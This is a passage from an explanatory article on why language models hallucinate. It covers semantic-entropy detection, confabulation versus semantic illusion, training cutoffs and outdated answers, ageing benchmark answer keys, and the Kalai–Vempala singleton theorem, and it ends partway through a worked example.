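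The table uses the simpler "discrete" version of the method, which estimates each cluster's probability by counting the answers in it, so it works even when a developer doesn't reveal the model's token probabilities. The main version uses those probabilities. It averages the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens, so that long answers don't look improbable just because they are long. It then adds up the resulting probabilities within each cluster and rescales the totals to sum to one. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well.

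Clustering can also go wrong. In one of their examples, a model answered a question about the launch of BSkyB's digital service with "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The software put these in separate clusters because a year doesn't imply a particular day. This raised the entropy enough for the answer to be classed as a likely confabulation, although all the samples were compatible with the correct answer.

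Farquhar and colleagues tested the method with six open models and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and simple mathematics. They withheld the passages that accompany some of the questions, because the models answered too accurately when given them. They scored the method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1.

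Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 across the 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.691 for entropy without clustering, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer is true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal state. The classifier did worse on question sets that differed from its training examples. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no examples of errors.

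The test measured how well each method detected wrong answers of any kind, because nobody had labelled which ones were confabulations. Semantic entropy is designed to detect only confabulations, yet it outperformed methods that can also detect other errors. Farquhar and colleagues infer from this that confabulations are a principal category of error. The evidence is indirect, because the other methods may simply have been weak. The open models tested, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, date from 2023, and the balance of error types may have changed since then.

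They also applied the discrete version to longer text. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and the researchers labelled 150 factual claims from these texts as true or false. For each claim, software wrote questions that the claim would answer, collected three new answers to each question, and measured how well they agreed with each other and the claim. This method identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

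An error that a model repeats every time has low semantic entropy, just as a reliably correct answer does. Farquhar acknowledged in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024) that if a model "makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that". He added that the most dangerous failures occur when a system is both confident and systematic.

### Wrong answers that persist

Kim and colleagues apply "confabulation" to errors that persist. Their October 2026 paper divides confident errors according to whether the model can give the right answer when someone asks again in a different way. The new attempt can change the phrasing of the question, the instructions or the sampling settings, but it can't add hints or change the model's weights. They sort questions into four groups:

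- **No hallucination:** the model answers the original question correctly.
- **Semantic illusion:** the original answer is wrong, but at least one other attempt gives the right answer.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no attempt gives the right answer, and the model admits doubt in at least one.
- **Confabulation:** every attempt gives a wrong answer without expressing doubt.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know that Noah built it. Kim and colleagues suggest that something similar happens when the words in a question lead a model to a wrong continuation that seems to fit, even though the model can produce the right one in other contexts.

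They attribute confabulation to knowledge that is absent from the training data, or that the model learned too weakly to retrieve. They expect that fixing these errors will take outside knowledge or retraining, whereas simple changes to the prompt or the sampling may be enough to fix semantic illusions.

For the full test, Kim and colleagues used 30 paraphrases of each question, three instructions that asked only for an answer, and five sampling settings. In a second version, they added an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. Labels from ten paraphrases agreed well with those from the full set, with a kappa of about 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Further attempts can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, because a correct answer still counts after later wrong ones. They therefore treat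 their confabulation rate as an upper limit on how often the model cannot access the knowledge.

This rule is lenient, since one correct answer is enough to count the knowledge as accessible. Suppose a model has not learned when the bridge opened but has a 10% chance of guessing the year on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, it has a 65% chance of guessing correctly at least once in ten. The typical semantic illusion in the study was close to this pattern, as one model answered a median of 17% of variants correctly and the other 13%. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases did not make the right answer more probable, which rules out hidden hints but not lucky guesses.

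### One set of answers, two results

The ten answers about the bridge give different results under the two tests. Suppose the model's original answer was 1912, and that a semantic entropy above 0.5 counts as high. For Farquhar and colleagues, 1912 is a confabulation because it is wrong and the semantic entropy is 1.03. For Kim and colleagues, it is a semantic illusion because three of the samples gave the right year, which shows that the knowledge was accessible. Other sets of answers can reverse the results or make the tests agree:

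| Ten answers to the original question | Answers to other versions | Semantic entropy | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 five times, 1911 three times, 1921 twice | Mixed | 1.03 | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| 1912 ten times | Always 1912 | 0 | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| 1912 five times, 1921 three times, 1907 twice | Never 1911 | 1.03 | Confabulation | Confabulation |
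| 1912 ten times | Sometimes 1911 | 0 | Not a confabulation | Semantic illusion |

Both teams attribute confabulation to missing knowledge, but they look for different signs of it. Farquhar and colleagues reason that a model without the relevant knowledge will spread its probability over several candidates, so its answers will vary. Kim and colleagues reason that if the knowledge is missing, no wording of the prompt can bring it out. The third row fits both accounts, since the model gives several years and never the right one.

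The second row is the hardest to interpret. A model that always answers 1912 may have trained on text that gives the wrong year. Farquhar and colleagues deliberately exclude this kind of error because it comes from bad data, not a lack of data. Kim and colleagues' test doesn't distinguish it from missing knowledge, so it counts as a confabulation. The test also counts a consistent but outdated answer as a confabulation, although the model is recalling something that used to be true.

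Both senses remain in use. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, published in April 2026, still describes confabulations as arbitrary or inconsistent across repeated answers. Two papers could therefore report opposite trends in "confabulation" for the same model and both be correct.

### What Kim and colleagues found

Before running their experiments, Kim and colleagues examined how other researchers treat these distinctions. They collected 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 32 (35%) defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, 36 as any factual error, 19 as output unfaithful to a source, and four as output that contradicts itself.

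They also surveyed 24 researchers who had been first author on a hallucination paper, without first revealing their own scheme. Only four said they had separated hallucination from uncertainty in their own work, although 23 thought researchers should. Nineteen chose the availability of knowledge, meaning whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies it, as one of the most important ways to classify hallucinations. Yet few papers in the audit tested whether the model lacked the fact before turning to outside knowledge. The audit followed 31 papers through to this question, and 15% of the full 91 concluded that outside knowledge was necessary. Most of those had never checked whether rewording the question would remove the error. The survey is small, but it suggests that researchers often don't apply distinctions they accept.

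The experiments covered 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Kim and colleagues applied them to two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using short factual questions from two collections, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The methods saw only the original question, never the paraphrases or the labels. The table shows how the wrong answers divided between the three labels, and how the methods that rely on signs of uncertainty performed on each:

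| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer-only instructions** | | | |
| Share of wrong answers | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Missed by detectors | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Detected errors corrected | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| **With an invitation to say "I don't know"** | | | |
| Share of wrong answers | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Missed by detectors | 50% | 36% | 31% |
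| Detected errors corrected | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

The invitation reduced confabulations from 36% to 4% of the wrong answers, and in nearly all of those cases the models expressed uncertainty instead. The models had no new information, so much of what looked like stubborn false belief depended on instructions that didn't let them express doubt. Semantic illusions rose slightly, from 62% to 64%, presumably because the extra instruction gave the models another chance to answer correctly.

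The few confabulations that remained were harder to detect. Detectors missed an average of 50% of them, compared with about a third when the models had only been told to answer. Miss rates varied greatly between detectors, with a standard deviation of more than 33 percentage points. Detectors that rely on doubt in the wording of a reply did worst on confabulations, which by definition express no doubt. Those that read the model's internal activity did best, so a model's computations may contain signs of an error that its words don't show.

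Semantic illusions and confabulations differed most clearly in how often they could be corrected. The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but less than 4% of the confabulations. Among these methods, those that compare several answers for consistency, as semantic entropy does, were best at correcting semantic illusions. This fits the first row of the bridge table, where Kim and colleagues classify answers that vary as semantic illusions. Only methods that add outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of confabulations, about 20%, and they too did better on semantic illusions. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added material often didn't include the fact the model lacked.

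The result is probably partly circular. If a confabulation is an error that no rewording corrects, methods based on rewording are bound to fail on it. Kim and colleagues reply that the gap also appears with methods that don't use paraphrases, including some that alter the model's internal calculations. However, the model has already answered every semantic illusion correctly at least once, so just drawing a fresh answer would correct some of them by chance, but very few confabulations. Some of the gap between 30% and 4% probably reflects this selection, and the study doesn't show how much.

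Kim and colleagues recommend trying about ten paraphrases before adding outside knowledge, since rewording a question often takes fewer resources than setting up a search system. They acknowledge that they tested a limited set of models, datasets and methods. Both models are small, and the questions have short, fixed answers, so the proportions may not hold for larger chatbots or for long replies.

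The study doesn't compare a model with a version trained on newer text, so it only partly tests its prediction that confabulations need outside knowledge or retraining. Its results do suggest a limit on what new text could fix. With answer-only instructions, the largest category of wrong answers, at 62%, was semantic illusions, for which the models could produce the correct answer without further training. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but in the other cases the model already contained the fact, and the error came from how it used that fact.

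## Training cutoffs and outdated answers

Newer training data does correct some wrong answers, namely those about facts that changed between the old cutoff and the new one. One such fact is who holds the post of British prime minister. When Andy Burnham took office in July 2026, he became the seventh holder since 2016, according to KIRO 7's *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade*.

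Suppose someone asks three closed-book models who Britain's prime minister is, and each model has learned its training data well. The dates in the table come from *Το βαλς των πρωθυπουργών στη Βρετανία εδώ και μία δεκαετία*, a list of recent prime ministers on the Greek news site Newsbeast.

| Training data ends | Likely answer | True until |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | Boris Johnson | September 2022 |
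| Early 2023 | Rishi Sunak | July 2024 |
| January 2026 | Keir Starmer | July 2026 |

Claude 2, which Anthropic released in July 2023 with a warning about continuing errors, belongs in the second row. If its training data had stopped in mid-2022, it would probably have named Johnson as British prime minister, ten months after he left office. The newer data made the right answer, Sunak, available, but that answer became outdated a year later when Starmer replaced him.

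The data is already months old when a model comes out. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5* gives January 2026 as the model's training cutoff and 9 June 2026 as its release date. "Starmer" remained correct for six weeks after the release, until Burnham became prime minister on 20 July, according to the UK government's page *The Rt Hon Andy Burnham MP* (2026). Anthropic has said it will not retire Fable 5 before June 2027, when the data will be more than 16 months old. A slightly later model, Claude Opus 5, has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, so it too would name Starmer. Anthropic's help page still listed Claude Opus 3 alongside Fable 5, and because Opus 3's data ends in August 2023, it would probably name Sunak.

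A later cutoff replaces one set of outdated facts with another. Suppose that 10% of the facts in some field change each year, and that people use a model from four to 16 months after its cutoff. About 3% of what the model learned about that field will be out of date at the start of that period and about 13% at the end. These percentages are the same for a 2023 cutoff as for a 2026 cutoff, but a shorter gap between cutoff and use would lower them.

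The answer to a question about a prime minister can obviously change. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) describe a less obvious case in *LLMLagBench*. They asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. Its answer relied on older US standards with higher, less protective thresholds. The answer didn't mention that the same level had become the EU's limit in February 2024, and it included no warning that the information might be out of date.

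### Why a cutoff is not a sharp line

People keep writing about an event for years afterward. In January 2026, the web held 18 months of articles and reference pages that called Starmer prime minister, but only a few weeks of text about anyone appointed in December. A developer who collects text in January will therefore usually get much less about the previous month than about the same month a year earlier, and a model trained on that text may learn recent facts only weakly.

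Anthropic publishes two dates for its models, a "training data" cutoff and a "reliable knowledge" cutoff, which can differ. For Fable 5, both are January 2026.

New collections of web pages also contain old text. An article from 2021 that calls Johnson the prime minister can stay online indefinitely, and software that copies the web in 2025 will copy it again. The date of a collection shows only when the pages were copied. The training data therefore contains many descriptions of Johnson as prime minister alongside newer ones of Starmer, often with no date in the sentence.

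*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to measure the effect, estimated models' "effective cutoffs" from perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average pretraining penalty (the negative natural logarithm of each token's probability) over the text. A model that gave every token a probability of 5% would have a perplexity of 20. Text that resembles the training data tends to have low perplexity, so comparing a model's perplexity on texts from different dates can indicate which period its knowledge best reflects.

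According to Pęzik and colleagues, this work found large mismatches in time and traced them to outdated material in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and to faulty deduplication. Deduplication is meant to remove repeated copies of a text, but copies that differ in a few words can remain, so an old version of a page may appear in the data many times and outweigh the newest version. The method requires access to a model's token probabilities, which restricted it to open models.

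Models are also often wrong about when facts were true. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, asked eight models for current facts and the relevant dates. On questions built from Wikipedia data, the models gave the right answer 57% of the time on average, but gave both the right answer and the right dates only 35% of the time. One model correctly named the king of Sweden but gave the wrong start date for his reign. A model that is wrong about when someone took office has a poor basis for judging whether that person has since left.

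In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.3 70B to ignore everything after a chosen year, then asked whether a historical event from that year or later had ever occurred. Although the model had already dated every event correctly, it failed to give the required "no" in 28% of cases on average. Better instructions reduced this to about 10%.

### Declared and measured cutoffs

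Pęzik and colleagues developed a test that doesn't require access to a model's probabilities. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, used a language model to write roughly 8,400 questions about them, and kept 1,713 after checking them by hand. They wanted questions about outcomes nobody could have predicted, such as the final score of a tennis match between Andy Murray and Matteo Berrettini. They rejected questions whose answers were available in advance, such as the date of Rosh Hashanah in 2022.

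Each model answered all the questions, about seven for each week of news, and was told to write "I don't know" if it didn't know. Another language model compared each answer with the reference answer and scored it 0, 1 or 2. Its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators on a sample of 500 questions.

A program then put the scores in order of event date and looked for sudden drops. It divided the timeline into segments, searching for the division that minimised the sum of the variation within segments and a penalty for each extra break. Without the penalty, the program could treat every week when scores happened to be low as a new cutoff. The method doesn't assume a single cutoff, so it can find several.

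The table compares the dates for seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. The "model's own claim" is the cutoff the model gave when asked.

| Model | Developer's declared cutoff | Model's own claim | Measured breaks | Refusals after the last break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
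| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 | 96% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 13% |

Asking a model for its training cutoff is an unreliable way to find it. Grok-4's stated cutoff was about a year too early, even though the model did well on questions about events up to late 2024.

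The cutoff dates that developers declare are better but can still mislead. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Its declared cutoff matches the second drop almost exactly, but its knowledge of the 22 months before that drop was patchier than its knowledge of earlier events. GPT-OSS-120B's scores dropped only once, ten months before its declared cutoff. It averaged 0.72 even before the drop, so training on text from a period did not ensure correct answers about that period.

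Pęzik and colleagues suggest that several breaks in one model reflect separate stages of training. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, may have had its main pretraining on data up to early 2023 and then a more limited update. This is plausible for any one model, but at least 13 of the models they tested, from nine developers, have a break in February 2023. It seems unlikely that all nine developers finished a training stage on data from the same month. A better explanation would be that a text source many developers use changed at that point, or that the test questions happen to become harder there.

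The refusals matter more to users than the exact dates. GPT-4o declined 99% of the questions about events after its break, which prevented nearly all the wrong answers it might have given. Gemma 3 4B also lacked the information it needed, but it declined only 13% of such questions and averaged 0.14 out of 2 on them. The difference probably comes from post-training and perhaps from size, since the larger Gemma declined more often.

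Training on more text can make this worse. Mistral Small 3.2 declined nearly every question about events in 2025 and answered the other 15 incorrectly. PLLuM 24B, a version of that model with additional pretraining, gave fully correct answers to 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff and scored 0 on 81% of them. Pęzik and colleagues attribute the difference to Mistral Small's stronger training to decline questions, the effect of which the later training apparently weakened.

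The test has some noise. A model can correctly guess the winner of a match between two named players half the time. The scoring model can also be too generous. For example, it can give credit to a reply that the boxer George Foreman is still alive when the question asks for the date of his death. Such errors make the drops in scores harder to see but would rarely create one.

### Former office-holders and invented ones

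A wrong answer about the current prime minister may be outdated, or it may name someone who has never held the office. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) separated these two cases in *The Geometry of Forgetting*. They asked six small open models 3,511 questions about who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned something in a given year between 2010 and 2026. They took the full list of holders, with dates, from an April 2026 copy of the public database Wikidata.

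Software matched each answer against the list and sorted it into one of five "temporal knowledge states". A fact had "drifted" if the correct holder for the year in question took over after the model's cutoff. The examples all come from Llama 2 7B, whose data ends in September 2022:

| State | Has the fact drifted? | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The answer is right | Mark Carney for the Bank of England in 2014 |
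| Anachronism | No | Names an earlier holder | Toshiba as the owner of Dynabook in 2020, instead of Sharp |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | Names the holder at the cutoff | Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, instead of Josh Shapiro |
| Stale-recall | Yes | Names someone who left before the cutoff | Thomas Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, instead of Luis Enrique |
| Confabulation | Yes | Names nobody on the list | Bilić as coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026, instead of Jelavić |

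"Confabulation" has yet another meaning here, which depends only on whether the name is on the list, not on whether the answer changes when someone asks again.

If a model trained to early 2023 answered "Sunak", the answer would be obsolete-current, the ordinary kind of outdated answer. Stale recall is stranger because the answer is already out of date when training finishes. Llama 2's answer about Tuchel is an example, since he had left Paris before the model's training data ended. Outdated pages in that data or the amount of text about a famous coach could explain the error.

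The next table shows what share of the sorted wrong answers about drifted facts were of each kind, calculated from the paper's counts. Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Model | Cutoff | Wrong answers | Holder at the cutoff | Earlier holder | Nobody on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | September 2022 | 1,219 | 14% | 16% | 71% |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 499 | 9% | 12% | 79% |
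| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 489 | 17% | 16% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | June 2024 | 263 | 7% | 7% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 262 | 21% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 257 | 11% | 16% | 73% |
| All six | | 2,989 | 13% | 15% | 72% |

Even where the world had changed since training, most wrong answers were not outdated. In 72% of cases the model named someone who, according to the list, had never held the post. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the software counted ambiguous names as matching nobody. The models are small, with two to nine billion parameters, and many of the questions concern obscure clubs and organisations. A large chatbot would presumably recall more real office-holders.

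Qwen 2.5's training data ends 21 months after Llama 2's. It gave 263 wrong answers about drifted facts, compared with Llama 2's 1,219, as one would expect when fewer posts have changed holders since training. But Qwen 2.5 gave only 261 correct answers about facts that had not drifted, while Llama 2 gave 279 and Gemma 2 9B, which has the same cutoff as Qwen 2.5, gave 763. The models differ in many ways besides their cutoffs, so this is not a clean test, but the date of Qwen 2.5's data plainly doesn't explain its low number of correct answers.

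Elbadry and colleagues put 59% of all answers outside the five states, in a sixth category called "Stable-Confab", which they used only to train their detectors. Their written rules for this category are unclear, but it seems to consist mainly of names that match nobody on the list, given in answer to questions about facts that had not drifted. If so, the most common result in the study was an invented answer to a question that did not require newer data.

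#### Looking for staleness inside the model

Elbadry and colleagues then tried to detect drift from the models' internal calculations. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded these at the start of each answer and trained a linear probe on them. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the fact has drifted. They tested the probe on facts that weren't in its training data.

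The probes scored between 0.83 and 0.95 on the AUROC scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and averaged 0.89 across the six models. Methods that measure uncertainty did little better than chance at the same task. Semantic entropy, for example, scored 0.54. A separate probe distinguished stale recall from confabulation with scores between 0.89 and 0.99. The lowest score, for Qwen 2.5, is uncertain because that model produced only 18 stale recalls.

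Stale recall is hard to detect from uncertainty because models are often confident about it. One common uncertainty cut-off missed 55% of stale recalls, and 31% of all stale recalls had higher confidence than the median correct answer. On average, though, the models were less certain about stale recalls than about correct answers, and least certain about confabulations, so uncertainty does give some information about the type of error. It probably failed to detect drift because the models also invented many names when asked about facts that hadn't drifted, so they were uncertain in both groups.

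It is less clear what the probe detects. A model trained on data up to September 2022 cannot contain the news that a coach lost his job in 2024, so the probe must rely on something that predicts change, such as how often football clubs replace their coaches or how long the last known coach had served. The year in the question is another clue. Elbadry and colleagues limited this clue by testing only on years after the cutoff, which lowered the scores by 0.07 on average. The year is still informative, because a post is more likely to have a new holder by 2026 than by 2024.

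They answer this objection with an experiment on pairs of models. They chose posts whose holders changed between the two models' cutoffs and asked both models the same questions. In every pair, the probe for the model with the earlier cutoff gave the higher score at least 97.5% of the time. They conclude that the probes detect each model's state of knowledge and not the wording of the question, but this doesn't quite follow. Each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff, so the two probes could have produced this result by learning different rules about years. Training a classifier on the questions alone, without any activations, would help settle this.

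The models make little use of the signal, whatever it is. When the researchers removed an estimate of the drift signal from Llama 2's activations, none of the 300 answers they checked changed. A developer with access to the activations could still use a probe to decide when a question needs a web search, but nobody has shown that this works for the largest models.

### Old passages and old answer keys

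Giving a model a document doesn't necessarily update its answer, because the document may be old. Kim, Wang and colleagues tested this with questions about who led the host country during a particular Olympic Games. Adding passages from Wikipedia raised GPT-4o's score from 79% to 90%, but lowered GPT-4's from 67% to 35% and Gemma 2 27B's from 78% to 41%. The search often returned passages about the right subject but the wrong period.

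Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, found a similar effect with BoolQ, a 2019 set of yes-or-no questions that come with supporting passages. They compared how often a model's answers matched current facts with how often they matched the original answer key. Without the passages, Qwen 2.5 7B matched current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than the key, but with them it matched the key 12.2 points more often than current facts. The model had learned some newer facts, but the old passages led it to give the earlier answers. Such answers are faithful to the passages but outdated for a user who wants current information.

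The answer keys themselves also age. Jiang and colleagues searched the web in July 2025 for current answers to the time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks. One of these, SelfAware, still gave China as the world's most populous country, although India has overtaken it. They also tested eight models and counted the current answers that the old keys marked wrong. Both percentages in the table are shares of the time-sensitive questions only:

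| Benchmark | Released | Outdated keys | Current answers marked wrong, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | July 2017 | 37% | 9–20% |
| BoolQ | May 2019 | 64% | 8–17% |
| Natural Questions | July 2019 | 24% | 10–24% |
| TruthfulQA | May 2022 | 37% | 8–23% |
| SelfAware | July 2023 | 28% | 11–22% |

These figures are probably somewhat too high. Annotators who checked a sample of the answers the search system had retrieved judged only about 90% to be accurate, so some of the apparent ageing is search error. The problem still affects any attempt to measure the benefit of newer training data. GPT-4o mini, one of the stronger models in the test, lost between 17% and 24% of the time-sensitive questions this way, usually more than the older Llama 2.

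Suppose a benchmark has 100 time-sensitive questions, and 30 of the answers in its key are out of date. A model trained on old data that matches the whole key scores 100. A newer model that gives the current answer to every question scores 70, even though its answers are more accurate. Replacing "Who is the UK prime minister?" with "Who was the UK prime minister in June 2024?" avoids this problem, because the answer to the dated question stays the same when a new prime minister takes office.

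## Why newer data leaves rare facts uncertain

In the study by Elbadry and colleagues, many of the office-holders that models invented seem to have been for posts that had not changed hands since training, so more recent facts would not have corrected them. A statistical argument from 2023 gives one reason models invent such answers. Any finite collection of text leaves out some facts, and a model trained to predict text will produce plausible substitutes for them. The argument assumes that every training sentence is true and that the world never changes, so it does not depend on false or outdated sources.

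### Facts that follow no rule

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish systematic facts from arbitrary ones. A model can learn the rule that makes 572 smaller than 120,523 and apply it to numbers it has never seen. Their example of an arbitrary fact is "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". This doesn't follow from a rule, so a model can't work it out if the training data doesn't report it.

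Pretraining rewards a model for giving sensible probabilities to sentences about rare facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch. These probabilities are useful in a phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna". But if a program uses them to write a whole sentence about someone's lunch, the sentence will look natural and almost certainly be false.

To find out how often this should happen, Kalai and Vempala analyze a simplified case. Each training document contains at most one arbitrary fact and is an independent random draw from a single unchanging source, and the model writes without a prompt. They then use a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 to estimate how much of the source is missing from the training data.

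The *Good–Turing estimate* approximates the chance that the next statement will give a fact missing from the training data. It equals the singleton rate, which is the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once. This works because, if one statement is removed at random, the remaining statements lack its fact only if that fact appeared once. Suppose ten statements give Einstein's birthday five times, Marie Curie's three times, and two other people's once each. The singleton rate is 2 in 10, so the chance that the next statement will be about somebody new is roughly 20%. The estimate is crude with ten statements but accurate with millions.

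A model that predicts this source well has to allow for new facts. If 20% of further statements will be new, a calibrated model gives about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. Calibration here means that statements the model generates with a given probability occur about that often, on average, in the source. The model can't tell which of the unseen statements are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. For training sets of *n* documents, and under a condition that makes all unseen statements about equally likely, Kalai and Vempala prove that the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

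hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√*n*

The third term is negligible for lunches, because false reports vastly outnumber true ones. For birthdays, which have 364 wrong dates for each right one, the term is about 82 percentage points, so the bound doesn't guarantee any errors. Later work by Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues removed this weakness.

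### Writing true statements and recognizing them

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extend the argument to question-answering models that can reply "I don't know". They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

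Their proof connects writing a true statement with judging whether a given statement is true. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true, in the proportions in which the source produces them, and half are false, with every possible falsehood equally likely. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if its own probability of writing that statement is above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible false statements, and otherwise rejects it. Without prompts, the result is:

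err ≥ 2*m* − *V*/*E* − *δ*

- *err* is the probability that the model writes a false statement.
- *m* is the share of test statements that the model misjudges.
- *V* is the number of valid statements, and *E* the number of false ones.
- *δ* measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the source's output that they make up.

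The factor of 2 comes from comparing how much each kind of misjudgement adds to *err* and to *m*. A false statement that the model accepts makes up only 1/(2*E*) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/*E*, so it adds at least twice as much to *err* as to *m*.

If the model rejects true statements, it writes each of them with a probability of at most 1/*E*, so their total probability is at most *V*/*E*. But a calibrated model must give the rejected statements as a group about as much probability as the source does, so whatever the true statements in the group don't receive must go to the false ones.

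Suppose a source states the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, and the training data covers 800 of them. A calibrated model that memorizes those 800 birthdays gives them 80% of its probability. It spreads the other 20% evenly over 365 dates for each of the remaining 200 people, so each possible birthday statement about them has a probability of 1 in 365,000. This is just below the threshold of 1 in 364,000, so the model rejects all of these statements, including the 200 true ones. The 200 true statements make up 20% of the source's output and 10% of the test, so *m* is 10%. *V*/*E* is 0.27% and *δ* is 0, which gives a minimum error rate of 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, slightly below 20% because its guesses are occasionally right.

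The link between writing and judging also applies to errors that missing facts don't cause. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. Whether a sentence begins "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", the model's prediction depends only on "out of", so it can't choose reliably between "her mind" and "his mind". For multiple-choice questions with *C* options and one right answer, they prove that the error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/*C*) times the lowest misjudgement rate that any model of the type can achieve. Here *C* is 2 and that misjudgement rate is one half, so the error rate is at least one half, however much text the model trains on.

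### The singleton theorem

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one right answer, that the answer is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions, and that there is only one way to write it. Some questions come up far more often than others. Each of the *N* training examples pairs a question with either the right answer or "I don't know", and users' questions come up in the same proportions. With a probability of at least 99%, any method of training then produces a model for which:

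err ≥ sr − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

- *sr* is the singleton rate: the number of questions that the data answers exactly once, divided by *N*.
- *W* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, which is 364 for a birthday. The 2 above it counts the valid replies, which are the right answer and "I don't know".
- The term with *N* allows for chance, both in the Good–Turing estimate and in the model's guesses.
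- *δ* again measures miscalibration, now with prompts and a threshold of 1/*W*.

If the training data never answers a question, the answer can't affect training. The proof therefore treats the answers to such questions as if they were drawn at random after training ended. Whatever answer the model gives, it can be right only by luck. The singleton rate estimates the total frequency of these questions.

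Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that nearly reaches this minimum. It memorizes every answer in the training data. For other questions, it outputs "I don't know" as often as the source does and otherwise picks an answer at random. With at least 99% probability, its error rate is at most sr − sr/(*M* + 1) + 13/√*N*, where *M* is the largest number of wrong answers to any question.

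This model gets every singleton right. Its errors are about facts missing from the data, and the singletons only indicate how common those missing facts are. According to the paper's summary, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, pretrained models should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts, but these needn't be the same facts. A real model may also fail to learn a fact that appeared only once, but the theorem does not depend on this.

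*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), an expanded version of the paper, compares several kinds of fact. Most country capitals appear many times in training data, so their singleton rate is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Some birthdays and dates of death appear in only one obituary. Books and articles usually appear in several places, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Something other than missing facts must therefore cause many of those errors, which is consistent with the theorem because it sets only a minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues add that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted relationship between singletons, calibration and errors.

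### What a data update does to the rate

The theorem makes it possible to estimate what an update would do for rare facts. All the numbers in this example are invented. A model has trained on 100 million biographical statements, 20 million of which give a fact that appears nowhere else in the data. The singleton rate is 20%. The developer then adds 25 million statements:

- 4 million repeat facts that had appeared once, each a different one, so those facts are no longer singletons.
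- 7 million state new facts once each.
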